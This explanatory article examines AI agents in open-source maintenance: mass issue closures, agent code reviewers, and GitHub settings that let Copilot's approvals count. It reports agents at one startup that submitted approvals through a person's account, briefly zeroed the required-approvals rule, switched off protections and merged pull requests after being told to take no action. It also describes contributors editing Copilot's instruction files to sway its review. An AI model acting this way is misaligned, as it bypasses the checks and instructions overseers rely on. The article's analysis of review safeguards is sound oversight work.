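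A ratio like this exaggerates the change when a project starts from almost nothing. A repository that used to close one issue every two months needs to close only four a month for an eightfold rise. The total of 578 averages about 44 per repository, which is substantial for volunteers with no free time but much less dramatic than the ratio.

The agent's contribution is also hard to separate from the maintainer's. At FSharp.Data, Syme switched on the agent but also started working on the library again, and he says that maintaining it became a joy. The report found that the most important factor was the rate at which human maintainers decided to act. This fits Syme's talk, in which he said that most of the repositories, but not all, had started moving again and that some were waiting for people. The agent apparently made it much easier for a willing maintainer to return to an old project, while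 a project without such a person got more unread pull requests.

In the later interview, Syme accepted that review is the bottleneck and argued that a low-quality change should never become a pull request. He wants each pull request to include evidence that the reviewer can check quickly. He gave an example from GitHub's own work, in which a test run took 120 seconds before a change and 15 seconds after it.

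According to a discussion thread on AI maintenance at fsprojects, a group of community F# projects on GitHub, maintainers merged about 80% of Repo Assist's pull requests. The examples come from repositories where Syme, who built Repo Assist, was using it himself, so he was judging his own tool's work. Repo Assist failed in another repository, FSharp.Data.SqlClient. Syme found the build and tooling in poor condition and began to overhaul them, but a community member had a different and better overhaul, so the project removed Repo Assist and closed all of its pull requests.

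### What a closed issue shows

The number of open issues is a poor measure of triage because it falls by one whether somebody fixed the bug, declined the request, found a duplicate or gave up waiting for a reply. An agent can reduce it quickly without solving anything, so mass closures like those by an agent called ClawSweeper are hard to interpret.

Backlogs rose and fell for similar reasons without language models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tracked open issues in seven software projects. In December 2025 the backlog of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, dropped sharply because maintainers and bots closed 5,951 stale issues in an end-of-year clean-up. The project behind the coding agent OpenCode had closed only 54.0% of its issues, leaving 3,965 open. VS Code looks much healthier on this measure, but closing stale issues doesn't show whether the editor had fewer bugs in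 January than in November.

*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) provides the closest thing to independent data on automated closures. Haque collected 600 reports from people, including screen reader users, who had trouble seeing or reading the interfaces of five AI coding tools. Of these, 263 concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Automated accounts closed 73.8% of the Claude Code reports in the sample. Only 11.3% of the closed reports were marked "completed", and even that label doesn't prove that anybody fixed the problem.

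Haque's figures cover one type of complaint about one product, and some of the automated accounts may have been rule-based bots that close inactive issues. Even so, they are a reason for caution about the headline numbers, because a chart of open issues would make all of these closures look like progress. By contrast, *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core community's scientific software, found that people had closed 79.13% of 15,760 issues, mostly because the work was complete.

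Liu and colleagues treat closure as a sign that a report received attention, and use the maintainers' replies to judge separately whether it was valid. They compare closures only after at least 90 days, to give reporters time to object or a bug time to return. By contrast, Vercel's results cover little more than four weeks.

Neither Grammel and Dodds nor Phillips says how many closed issues were later reopened. That number would be useful, but it would miss some mistakes, because an ordinary reporter lacks the triage access needed to reopen an issue that a maintainer or an agent has closed. A reporter who disagrees has to comment and hope that someone reads it, file the issue again, or give up. IssueLighter argues that maintainers need to know why a report is invalid so that they can explain it to the reporter. A specific reason also gives the reporter something to dispute.

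A few sources indicate how contributors feel about automated replies. The fsprojects thread mentions negative reactions from people who received them on very old issues. Someone who reported a bug in 2018 has probably found a workaround or moved on, and may not welcome a program asking them to look at it again. At Django, a Python web framework, the maintainers turned off automated reviews and said that unreviewed AI output in pull requests and tickets usually adds noise. They still accept contributors who use such tools privately and check the results. Phillips says that Astro's maintainers also worried about seeming impersonal, but that they now talk to users more, on the chat service Discord and in discussions of new features. This is the maintainers' impression, and it can't include people who stopped reporting bugs.

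A project could learn more by having a maintainer re-read a random sample of the issues its agent closed. If the maintainer disagreed with 10 closures out of 100, the project could estimate the error rate at about 10%, and it might learn from the mistakes which kinds of issue the agent should leave open. For bugs, Astro's "fix verified" label already provides part of a better measure, because someone who had the problem has to say that it is gone.

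## How reliable are agents as code reviewers?

When a maintainer approves a pull request, the rest of the project usually assumes that the reviewer found no serious defect, the change suits the project, and somebody other than the author understands it. All three are easy to establish for the formatting fix. For the renamed argument, one can be true without the others. An agent might correctly confirm that every call in the repository uses the new name, but that check doesn't establish whether the maintainers are willing to break other people's programs or who will deal with the complaints.

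Researchers have studied these three claims unevenly. There are published catch rates for defects in the Linux kernel, and a recent benchmark tests whether agents notice design issues. The largest studies cover pull requests on GitHub and mostly record whether projects merged them, which is a poor guide to review quality. None of these studies tests whether anyone understood the code.

### Catching defects in the Linux kernel

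Kernel developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Sashiko is an agent that reads the patches and replies with comments on the code, but its reviews are advisory and the maintainers still decide. According to its documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, each review has eleven stages. The first two examine the purpose of the patch and whether the code matches its description. Five more look for particular kinds of problem, such as memory errors, faulty locking and security holes. The remaining stages remove duplicates, drop concerns that turn out to be wrong when checked against the code, estimate severity and write the email.

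Sashiko's developers tested it on the bugs behind the 1,000 most recent kernel commits tagged as fixes. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs. Human reviewers had let all of them through, so the documentation suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level.

The test can't compare Sashiko with human reviewers, because it includes only bugs that people missed, so human reviewers automatically score zero. The bugs they caught never reached the kernel and aren't in the sample, so the test doesn't show what share of those Sashiko would find. Its success on about half of the missed bugs is good evidence for adding an agent to human review, but much weaker evidence for replacing human review with one.

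False alarms are harder to count. Sashiko's documentation estimates the rate as "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and says most are debatable cases. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 48 review threads that found 16 incorrect reviews. It also reports that maintainers replied to 21.2% of Sashiko's emails and confirmed 9.3% of its reviews. If both percentages refer to the same set of emails, maintainers confirmed about 44% of the ones they answered. The unanswered reviews were not necessarily wrong, since 55.29% of kernel patches over the past year also received no response.

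To find out which reports were real, Wu and colleagues then built ReproCue, a system of agents that tries to turn Sashiko's written reports into proofs of concept, programs that trigger the reported bugs. One report concerned a patch that added a new type of hash to the kernel's cryptography code. Hashes don't need a key, so the patch left out the function that sets one, but older code called that function without checking that it existed, which could crash the kernel. The new lines look harmless by themselves. To see the crash, a maintainer would have to build the kernel with the right options and write a small program that the kernel will load.

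ReproCue produced working programs for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reviews, and maintainers confirmed 34 of those (69.4%), so at least a third of the 100 reviews described real bugs. The other 66 remain uncertain because a bug can be real but very hard to trigger.

Confirmations rose from 9.3% to 69.4% partly because ReproCue drops reports that it can't reproduce before a maintainer sees them. That is still useful to a busy maintainer. In one disputed case, about 50 hours passed on the mailing list between Sashiko's report and the developer's acknowledgement, while ReproCue wrote a proof of concept in about one hour. But a proof of concept only helps with bugs that the agent has reported, not the roughly 46% that Sashiko missed in its developers' test.

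### Judging whether a change fits

A correct patch can still be the wrong choice for a project. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that clears a large block of memory so that old data doesn't leak. The kernel has two functions for this. The first can be faster overall, while the second regularly lets other tasks run. A reviewer suggested switching from the first to the second. Neither choice is a bug, and which is better depends on how the kernel is configured.

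Choices like this are common. Zhou and colleagues sampled 600 review threads posted to the kernel's memory-management lists between 2021 and August 2026, and estimated that 60.29% contained at least one design trade-off. Three language models labelled the threads by majority vote, so the estimate depends on what the models count as a trade-off.

To test agents, the researchers assembled 72 sets of patches with 79 trade-offs that human reviewers had raised. Each agent saw the code as it stood at the time. The best existing reviewer was Sashiko, with an F1 score of 0.213. F1 combines recall R, the share of the trade-offs that the agent finds, with precision P, the share of its findings that are right:

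F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent would get this score if it found 21.3% of the trade-offs and was right in 21.3% of the cases where it claimed to see one. A score as low as Sashiko's means that it missed most of the trade-offs in the answer key, or that most of the ones it raised weren't in the key, or both. The answer key includes only what human reviewers mentioned, so an agent may lose marks for raising a different but sensible objection.

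The researchers' own system, DesignLore, looks up how maintainers settled similar questions in old mailing-list discussions. It scored 0.259 at about half of Sashiko's cost, and the gain held across three agent systems and four underlying models. Access to a project's past decisions helps a little. The kernel is a favourable case because its developers argue in public and keep the archives, yet only 33.91% of the sampled threads contained a question with a relevant precedent. Cobra's creator says that much of what he knows about his library was never written down, so an agent can't look it up.

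METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgement with automated tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check fixes for real GitHub issues. Four maintainers from three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 of these patches and said whether they would merge them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers were not told whether a human or an agent had written each patch.

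The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore rescaled the results so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue.

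An agent that approves whatever passes the tests would therefore let in a lot of code that maintainers want changed. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though they worked without CI and on old issues, which may have made them more cautious. An agent that disagrees with a maintainer 30% of the time might therefore disagree no more often than another maintainer would.

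METR tested coding agents, not review agents, and its newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, from 2025. Each had one attempt and no feedback. METR says better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems, so the size of the gap may well be out of date. The cause of the gap is more lasting, because tests check only what somebody thought to test.

### Why merge rates are a poor measure of review

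It would be convenient to judge review agents by what happens to the pull requests they review. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, did this with AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by coding agents. They selected pull requests that had received comments but no formal verdict, and compared those where only review agents had commented with those where only people had:

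| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that agents can't effectively replace human reviewers. They may be right, but the table is weak evidence for this. Maintainers comment on changes that interest them, so pull requests with only automated comments are more likely to be ones nobody wanted. The agents in the sample also never approved anything or formally requested changes, so the study couldn't evaluate agent approvals.

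The researchers also examined the comments on the 98 pull requests in the first group that projects closed without merging. They counted a comment as "signal" if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor architecture, and checked the matches by hand. On 59 of the 98, less than about a third of the comments qualified. But they didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, so it's unclear whether those were any better. The keywords may also miss useful comments. GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general-purpose review agent, had commented on 36 of the 98. The researchers name products such as Copilot but not the models behind them, so the results can't show whether newer models write better comments.

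A rejection often has little to do with the code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent-written pull requests with human comments, from GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Of the 353 rejected, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were duplicates, had been overtaken by other changes, had gone inactive or had similar process problems. The remaining 33.1% gave no visible reason. Even if every unexplained rejection was due to a defect, nearly a third of the rejections would not be evidence of bad code.

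Merges are also hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged pull requests in the sample, 79.1% were merged with no visible revision after feedback and no commits from a reviewer. The code may have been good, or the review may have been cursory, and the record doesn't show which.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes two pull requests that show that merge decisions depend on more than the code. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Two minutes later, a maintainer's account posted a comment labelled as the work of AI agents. The pull request received no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and its author merged it seven minutes after that,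 though other circumstances may have changed in those four weeks.

The same study compared 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests from five repositories in the first half of 2025. Once someone other than the author had approved a change, projects merged 95% of the agents' and 96% of the humans'. Among closed performance fixes in a separate sample, the rates were 95% and 94%. These rates show that projects act on approvals, but not whether the approvals were right or whether approved agent code is as good as approved human code. Approval is usually the last obstacle before a merge, so both groups would have high rates even if reviewers were careless. Reviewers approved a smaller share of the agents' changes (35%) than of the humans' (53%). The figures also don't separate approvals by people from approvals by agents.

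To find out whether merged changes worked, Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes that were supposed to make software faster:

- 18 delivered an improvement that met the study's standard.
- 3 helped, but by less than the pull request had claimed.
- 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or returned a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix to a Java library replaced a simple scan with a faster search that missed a key if the user had inserted keys in descending order. Another, to a program that limits how often clients may connect, let blocked clients back in once more than 1,024 were active.

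The tests that came with the fixes were little help to reviewers. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't distinguish a working fix from one that did nothing. The researchers chose small, self-contained fixes that were easy to run, and say that this may exaggerate the failure rate. The pull requests date from October 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current agents. Still, running the code gives a project evidence about whether fixes work, which a merge rate doesn't.

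Another reason to doubt agents as reviewers is that one trained to predict merges could do well without learning to find a single bug. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used models to predict whether a project would merge a pull request from facts available when it opened, such as the length of the description, the size of the change and the popularity of the repository. The best models achieved F1 scores above 0.95 without analysing what the code does. However, if 90% of the pull requests were merged, a program that always predicted "merged" would score about 0.95 too.

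These records are no better at showing whether anyone understood a change. In crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent-written pull requests had an AI-generated review posted from a maintainer's account, and on 162 that review was the only comment from anyone but the author. A researcher counting comments from human accounts would have counted these as human reviews, though possibly nobody had read the changes. Human approvals can also show little sign of scrutiny. On one fix that Devin wrote for the scheduling software Cal.com, one maintainer asked for a stricter performance test, another approved with "LGTM", and the change was merged 1.1 hours after it was opened. Nobody reported checking the claim that it made the code 85 times faster.

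A project could test understanding more directly by asking a reviewer, some weeks later, to explain a change or fix a bug in it. An agent might pass this test if it can reread the code each time. The project may still want a person who can do the same, because an agent's explanation doesn't help much if no maintainer can judge it.

### How many defects get through?

A catch rate doesn't by itself tell maintainers how far to trust an approval. Suppose a share *p* of proposed changes is defective. The reviewer catches a share *r* of the defective ones and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the good ones. The defective changes that get through are then p(1 − r) of the total, and the good ones are (1 − p)(1 − f), so the share of approved changes that are defective is:

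p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and blocks 60% of the defective changes and 20% of the good ones. It then approves 40 defective changes and 720 good ones, so about 5.3% of the approved changes are defective, roughly half the original 10%.

The same agent has blocked 60 defective changes and 180 good ones, so three quarters of its objections are wrong. An agent can therefore be fairly useful to users, who get fewer bugs, but infuriating to contributors.

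This also shows why Sashiko's "20%" needs care. In the formula, *f* is the share of good changes that the agent blocks. The documentation doesn't define its rate, which could instead be the share of the agent's objections that are wrong. Suppose that 10% of patches are defective and Sashiko makes at most one objection to each. With its catch rate of 53.6%, the two readings give these results for 1,000 patches:

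| Meaning of "20% false positives" | Good patches wrongly blocked | Defective share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of objections are wrong | About 13 | 5.0% |
| 20% of good patches draw an objection | 180 | 6.1% |

The defect rates are close, but the second agent would create more than ten times as many needless arguments. Maintainers who track only the bugs that get through would hardly notice the difference.

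The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds. Before review, the odds that a change is defective are p/(1 − p). An approval multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). For the agent above, this factor is 0.4/0.8, so an approval halves the odds, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18. If r and f are equal, the factor is 1 and an approval carries no information. For example, an agent that objects to 20% of changes at random catches 20% of the defects, but the changes it approves have the same defect rate as before review.

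The starting rate *p* matters as much as the agent does. The following values are illustrations, not measurements, and all assume that the agent catches 60% of defects and blocks 20% of good changes:

| Defective before review | Defective among approvals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 17.6% |

A project could reasonably accept the first row for formatting fixes and refuse the last for code from strangers. It also needs its own estimate of *r* for each kind of change, because an agent that is good at spotting memory errors in C may be bad at noticing that a renamed argument breaks someone's program. The formula also counts every defect equally, so a 5% defect rate understates the risk if the agent's misses include most of the security holes.

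### A second reviewer with the same blind spots

Suppose a project has one agent that catches 60% of defects, adds a second that catches the same share, and requires approval from both. If the agents make mistakes independently, the second misses 40% of what the first missed, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second catches nothing new, and 40% still get through.

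Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of defects and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With *m* = 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 28%. The second reviewer is still worth having, but a project that assumed the two reviewers' errors were independent would expect only 16%.

Two copies of the same model may well make similar mistakes because they learned from the same data. If a misleading comment in the code leads one to treat a check as unnecessary, it will probably mislead the other too. Their mistakes needn't be identical, though. According to Sashiko's documentation, the program may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice. A second run can therefore catch bugs that the first missed by chance, but it is unlikely to catch the kinds that the model doesn't recognise.

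A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each agent wrongly blocks 20% of good changes and their errors are independent, together they block 36%. In the earlier example, adding the second reviewer cuts the share of approved changes that are defective from 5.3% to 2.7%, but raises the number of good changes blocked from 180 to 324.

The same problem arises when the author and the reviewer run the same model. If the model writes a bug because it is wrong about how a library works, the reviewer may miss the bug for the same reason. A catch rate measured on old kernel bugs could therefore overstate how many bugs the agent would catch in its own code. If the catch rate *r* fell from 60% to 30% on such code, with everything else unchanged, 8.9% of approved changes would be defective instead of 5.3%.

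Agents already review a good deal of code written by the same product. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records up to April 2026 for pull requests that were both written and reviewed by agents. They found 248,641, about 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. In 208,145 of these, or 84%, the author and a reviewer were the same product, most often Copilot reviewing Copilot. The researchers looked only at reviews by AI, so they couldn't tell whether a person had also reviewed the change.

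There is weak evidence that agents are not more lenient when reviewing code from their own product. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each averaged 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on such code, while OpenAI's Codex showed almost no difference. But a few pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the code in the two groups may have differed in size or difficulty. More comments also don't necessarily mean more bugs found.

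The study can't determine whether author and reviewer share blind spots, because its records don't show which changes were defective or which models the products used. Copilot may use different models to write and review a pull request, and it may review a Cursor pull request with the same model that wrote it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose testing for shared blind spots by planting known bugs and security holes in realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

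A project can run a small version of this itself. Sashiko's developers started from past fixes, which any project with a few years of history has. The maintainers could collect 100 changes that later turned out to contain a bug, give them to two review agents, and count the bugs that both miss. If the first misses 40 and the second misses 38 of those same 40, the second has added two catches, regardless of how many bugs it catches on its own. The maintainers should also include some good changes, since an agent that objects to everything would get a perfect score on the bugs.

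Checks that don't rely on a model's reading of the code are less likely to share a model's mistakes. Running a proof of concept shows whether it crashes the kernel, and Astro's reporters install a fix to find out whether it works. These checks also have gaps, as the tests in the performance study show, but a model's misunderstanding of a library won't by itself stop a program from crashing.

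## When does an agent's approval count towards a merge?

An agent that misses 40% of defects can do only limited harm while its reviews are advisory, because a person still has to approve each change. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve, but only an approval counts towards a merge rule that requires approval. GitHub's own review agent, Copilot code review, could only comment until September 2026. Administrators can now let it approve changes, and its approvals count like a teammate's.

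### What the platform checks

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) lists four things GitHub records about an approval: the account, the revision of the code, the verdict and the time. Branch protection compares these records with the project's rules when someone tries to merge. It can't check whether the reviewer read the code.

Suppose a project requires one approval and a passing test run, and a contributor opens the pull request that renames the argument. She can't approve it herself, so a maintainer reviews and approves it. The contributor then pushes another commit (a saved set of changes). If the project has turned on GitHub's rule that dismisses approvals after new commits, the maintainer has to review the pull request again. Without that rule, the contributor could get approval for a harmless version and then merge a different one.

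A project can also require approval from particular people. It can name code owners for each part of the repository and require approvals from a named team for files that match a pattern. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two approvals from a security team for any change to authentication files. A library could use the same rule to send every change in its public interface, including the renamed argument, to the people who plan that interface.

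Manji turned the basic rule into a test that a project can run on merges it has already made. If *h* is the last commit on the pull request and *t* is the time of the merge, the test has two conditions:

1. Before *t*, an account other than the author's approved *h*. This was that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody dismissed it.
2. Of the required test runs on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one passed and finished before *t*.

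On a protected branch, GitHub should already guarantee both. The test is still useful because it finds merges made while protection was off and merges into branches the rules didn't cover.

Dismissals are common on a busy project. At Bashi AI, the London startup where Manji is technical lead, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in under three weeks. In 26 cases somebody had added commits on top of the approved code. In 51 a developer or agent had rewritten the branch's history, and in the other 29 the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main one. One of the company's engineers described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort". A strict dismissal rule therefore produces many repeat approvals that involve hardly any reading, and a team may understandably want to hand those to an agent.

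### Copilot as an adviser

GitHub sells both Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests, and Copilot cloud agent, previously called the coding agent, which writes them. *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com*, guidance that GitHub's owner, Microsoft, published before the change, describes the reviewer's role as advisory and recommends relying on people for architectural decisions and final sign-off.

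GitHub also restricted who could approve the coding agent's work. In July 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, a person who had assigned an issue to Copilot couldn't approve the resulting pull request in a repository that required approvals. Without this restriction, one person could have requested a change and then approved it, because GitHub treats Copilot as the author and the ordinary rule against approving one's own change would not have applied.

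GitHub later changed the restriction so that the person who asked for the change may submit an approval, but it doesn't count towards the required number. Another reviewer must therefore approve before the merge. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* still has this rule.

By default, a person also has to inspect Copilot's code and click "Approve and run workflows" before GitHub's CI workflows run on it, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets. Clicking the button only allows the tests to run and doesn't count as an approving review. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove this step, so that they find out sooner whether the tests pass.

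### The setting GitHub added in September

In late August 2026, Copilot code review began giving full reviews of the coding agent's pull requests when a repository's settings automatically requested them. It had previously given only limited reviews in those cases. GitHub also removed the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines on what Copilot would review.

On 1 September, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't affect merging. If administrators allow it, Copilot can also formally approve the pull request, which counts towards the required number of approvals. New commits dismiss Copilot's approval, and someone can then ask it for another review.

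Approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels:

| Level | What its administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on everywhere, off everywhere or on for selected repositories, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose the file paths that Copilot may approve |

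An organisation administrator can turn on agent approvals for every repository at once, so an open-source project that belongs to a large organisation may not make this decision itself.

The feature was still in public preview in late October, so GitHub may change it. GitHub was still advising users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, even though a repository that requires one approval can now merge changes without a human review. On 30 November GitHub published a post, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), about rebuilding the reviewer to combine the findings of several model runs. The rebuild doesn't change when the reviewer's approval counts. GitHub estimates that the default tier finds 61% of real issues.

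GitHub doesn't explain, in the announcement or in its guides to the two agents, whether Copilot's approval counts on code that Copilot wrote. The rule that "another reviewer must approve" excludes the person who requested the change, but GitHub introduced it before Copilot code review could approve anything. The review agent has its own account, so a check that only compares the author's account with the reviewer's might well accept its approval.

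If such approvals do count, one person could assign an issue and leave the rest to Copilot. The coding agent would write the change, and the review agent, which may miss the same errors, would approve it. With automatic merging on and the workflow button off, the code could reach the main branch before anybody had read it. A project can rule this out by requiring an approval from a code owner and listing only people as owners.

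### One approval, documentation only

Suppose a library requires one approval and a passing test run, and its administrator lets Copilot's approval count only for files in the `docs/` folder.

If the formatting fix re-indents an example program in that folder, Copilot can approve it and no person has to review it. Somebody still has to press the merge button, unless the project has turned on automatic merging. A person has to approve the same ten-line fix if it re-indents a source file. Renaming the argument always needs a person's approval, because the function is in the source code.

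The table shows how many people must approve each change under different settings. It assumes that Copilot gives at most one approval, and that its approval doesn't count if the pull request changes any file outside the permitted paths.

| Approvals required | Where Copilot's approval counts | Formatting fix in `docs/` | Formatting fix in source code | Renamed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nowhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
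| 1 | `docs/` only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Nowhere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | `docs/` only | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A project that requires one approval could raise the number to two when it turns Copilot on, so that a person still has to approve each change. But if a project already requires two and lets Copilot supply one, only one person has to approve each change instead of two, even though the written rule hasn't changed.

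The assumption about mixed changes needs testing. GitHub says repository administrators can use file paths to control which Copilot approvals count, but its guide doesn't cover a pull request that changes both permitted and other files. The renamed argument is such a change, because a careful author will update the documentation along with the code. Maintainers can test this with a throwaway pull request that changes both kinds of file. An author could also split the work into two pull requests, and Copilot could then approve the documentation one by itself. If that one merged first, the manual would include an argument name that didn't exist yet.

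File paths are also a rough guide to risk. Under this configuration, a formatting fix in source code needs a person's approval, although a formatter can verify it almost perfectly. Projects that build their documentation with Sphinx usually keep a Python configuration file in the documentation folder, and that file runs whenever someone builds the documentation. A project would be safer counting an agent's approval only for plain text files in `docs/` than for the whole folder.

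GitHub excludes log files, SVG images and dependency files such as `package.json` from Copilot's review. Documentation often contains SVG diagrams, so a pull request could stay within the permitted paths and still include a file that Copilot hasn't examined. GitHub doesn't explain whether Copilot can approve such a pull request. The simplest precaution is to leave these file types out of the permitted paths.

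A contributor can also influence Copilot's review by editing its instructions in the same pull request. Copilot follows instructions kept in the project's repository, and it reads them from the branch under review instead of the main branch so that maintainers can try out new instructions before merging them. A project that lets Copilot approve should therefore require a person's approval for any change to those instruction files.

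### Asking again until the answer is yes

A review agent may give different answers about the same code, so it matters how often an author can request a review. Repeating an advisory review catches more bugs, because each bug only has to be flagged once. In an example from GitHub's November post, a reviewer with a 60% chance of flagging a particular bug on each pass has a 94% chance of finding it in three independent passes.

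The arithmetic reverses when the author is waiting for an approval. Suppose the reviewer approves whenever it fails to flag the bug, and the author requests another review after each refusal without fixing anything. Only one pass has to miss the bug. If each pass flags it with probability *p*, the chance that the author gets an approval within *n* passes is:

1 − pⁿ

With *p* at 60%, the chance that at least one pass approves the buggy change is 40% after one pass, 64% after two and 78% after three. Under these assumptions, repeated reviews would catch nearly every such bug if used as advice, but would let most of them through if a single approval were enough to merge.

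Repeated reviews by the same model are not fully independent, so these figures are only illustrative. If the model nearly always finds a bug, requesting another review rarely helps the author. The effect is largest for bugs that the model catches about half the time. An honest author could also benefit by accident, for example by pushing a small unrelated edit and requesting a fresh review. A project can limit the problem by sending a pull request to a person once Copilot has declined to approve it. GitHub's rebuilt reviewer should also help, because it combines several passes into one verdict.

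### When an agent uses a person's account

Copilot's approval appears under Copilot's name, but when an agent works through a developer's account, its activity appears under the developer's name, as happened with the AI-generated reviews in crewAI.

Manji's study of his own company gives the most detailed account of how this affects required approvals. The company, Bashi AI, builds credit-analysis software for investment funds and was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. It planned to show the auditors that someone other than the author had approved every change. The engineering team was Manji and two engineers, and Manji ran many Claude Code sessions, mostly through his own GitHub account. He analysed 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and associated 657 of them with agents.

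From 3 October the approval rule applied without interruption. All 263 merges into the main branch from then on, leaving out those by dependency bots, had a valid approval and a passing test. Manji traced who had given the approvals:

| Account that approved | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's account, mostly used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's account | 7 |
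| Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, on a change marked as involving an agent | 57 |
| Manji's, with an agent submitting the approval | An engineer's account, on an unmarked change | 14 |

Of the 263 merges, 71 (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted as Manji. In 57 of those 71, an agent had also worked on the code, yet GitHub recorded one person approving another's work.

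In some of those 71 cases, Manji made the decision and had an agent pass on his approval. In others, he left the decision to an agent that he had told to review the change critically. He can't tell which were which because he kept no record. He also had no session logs from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents drafted the reviews and that a person checked their findings before posting, so agents may have submitted some of the engineers' approvals too.

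That engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes before the fix. Branch protection ignores conditions written in the text of an approval, so a reviewer who wants something done before the merge has to request changes.

Through Manji's account, the agents could also change branch protection settings, and every such change he found in the logs came from an agent. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair that began the next day, scripts switched off the rules for administrators while each merge went through. Written instructions didn't reliably prevent unwanted merges either. In August, an agent merged two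 pull requests after Manji had told it to research a question and take no action.

On 14 October an agent combined a chain of eight pull requests, each built on the one below. It merged the upper seven into one another in 58 seconds. The branches in the middle had no protection, so six of these merges went through with approvals of older revisions and before tests on the new code had started. This did not violate the company's policy, which covered only code entering the main branch or production. When the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub dismissed the old approval, an engineer approved the new version and the tests ran again. The history still lists the technical lead as having performed the seven merges, although the agent planned and carried them out.

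The evidence comes from one private repository and three people, and the rule was in force without a break for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers who answered his questions and used Claude to help analyse the data. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% therefore can't be taken as an estimate for other companies, let alone for open-source projects, where strangers send in much of the code. But any maintainer who gives an agent their own login and asks it to approve something will produce the same kind of record, whatever the size of the company or project.

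### Counting people instead of accounts

Manji recommends giving each agent its own account and keeping people's approval credentials away from agents. He adds that separate accounts are not enough, because a GitHub account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The project should therefore require approval from a code owner, list only people as owners and let only people change branch protection. Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account, so these proposals remain untested there.

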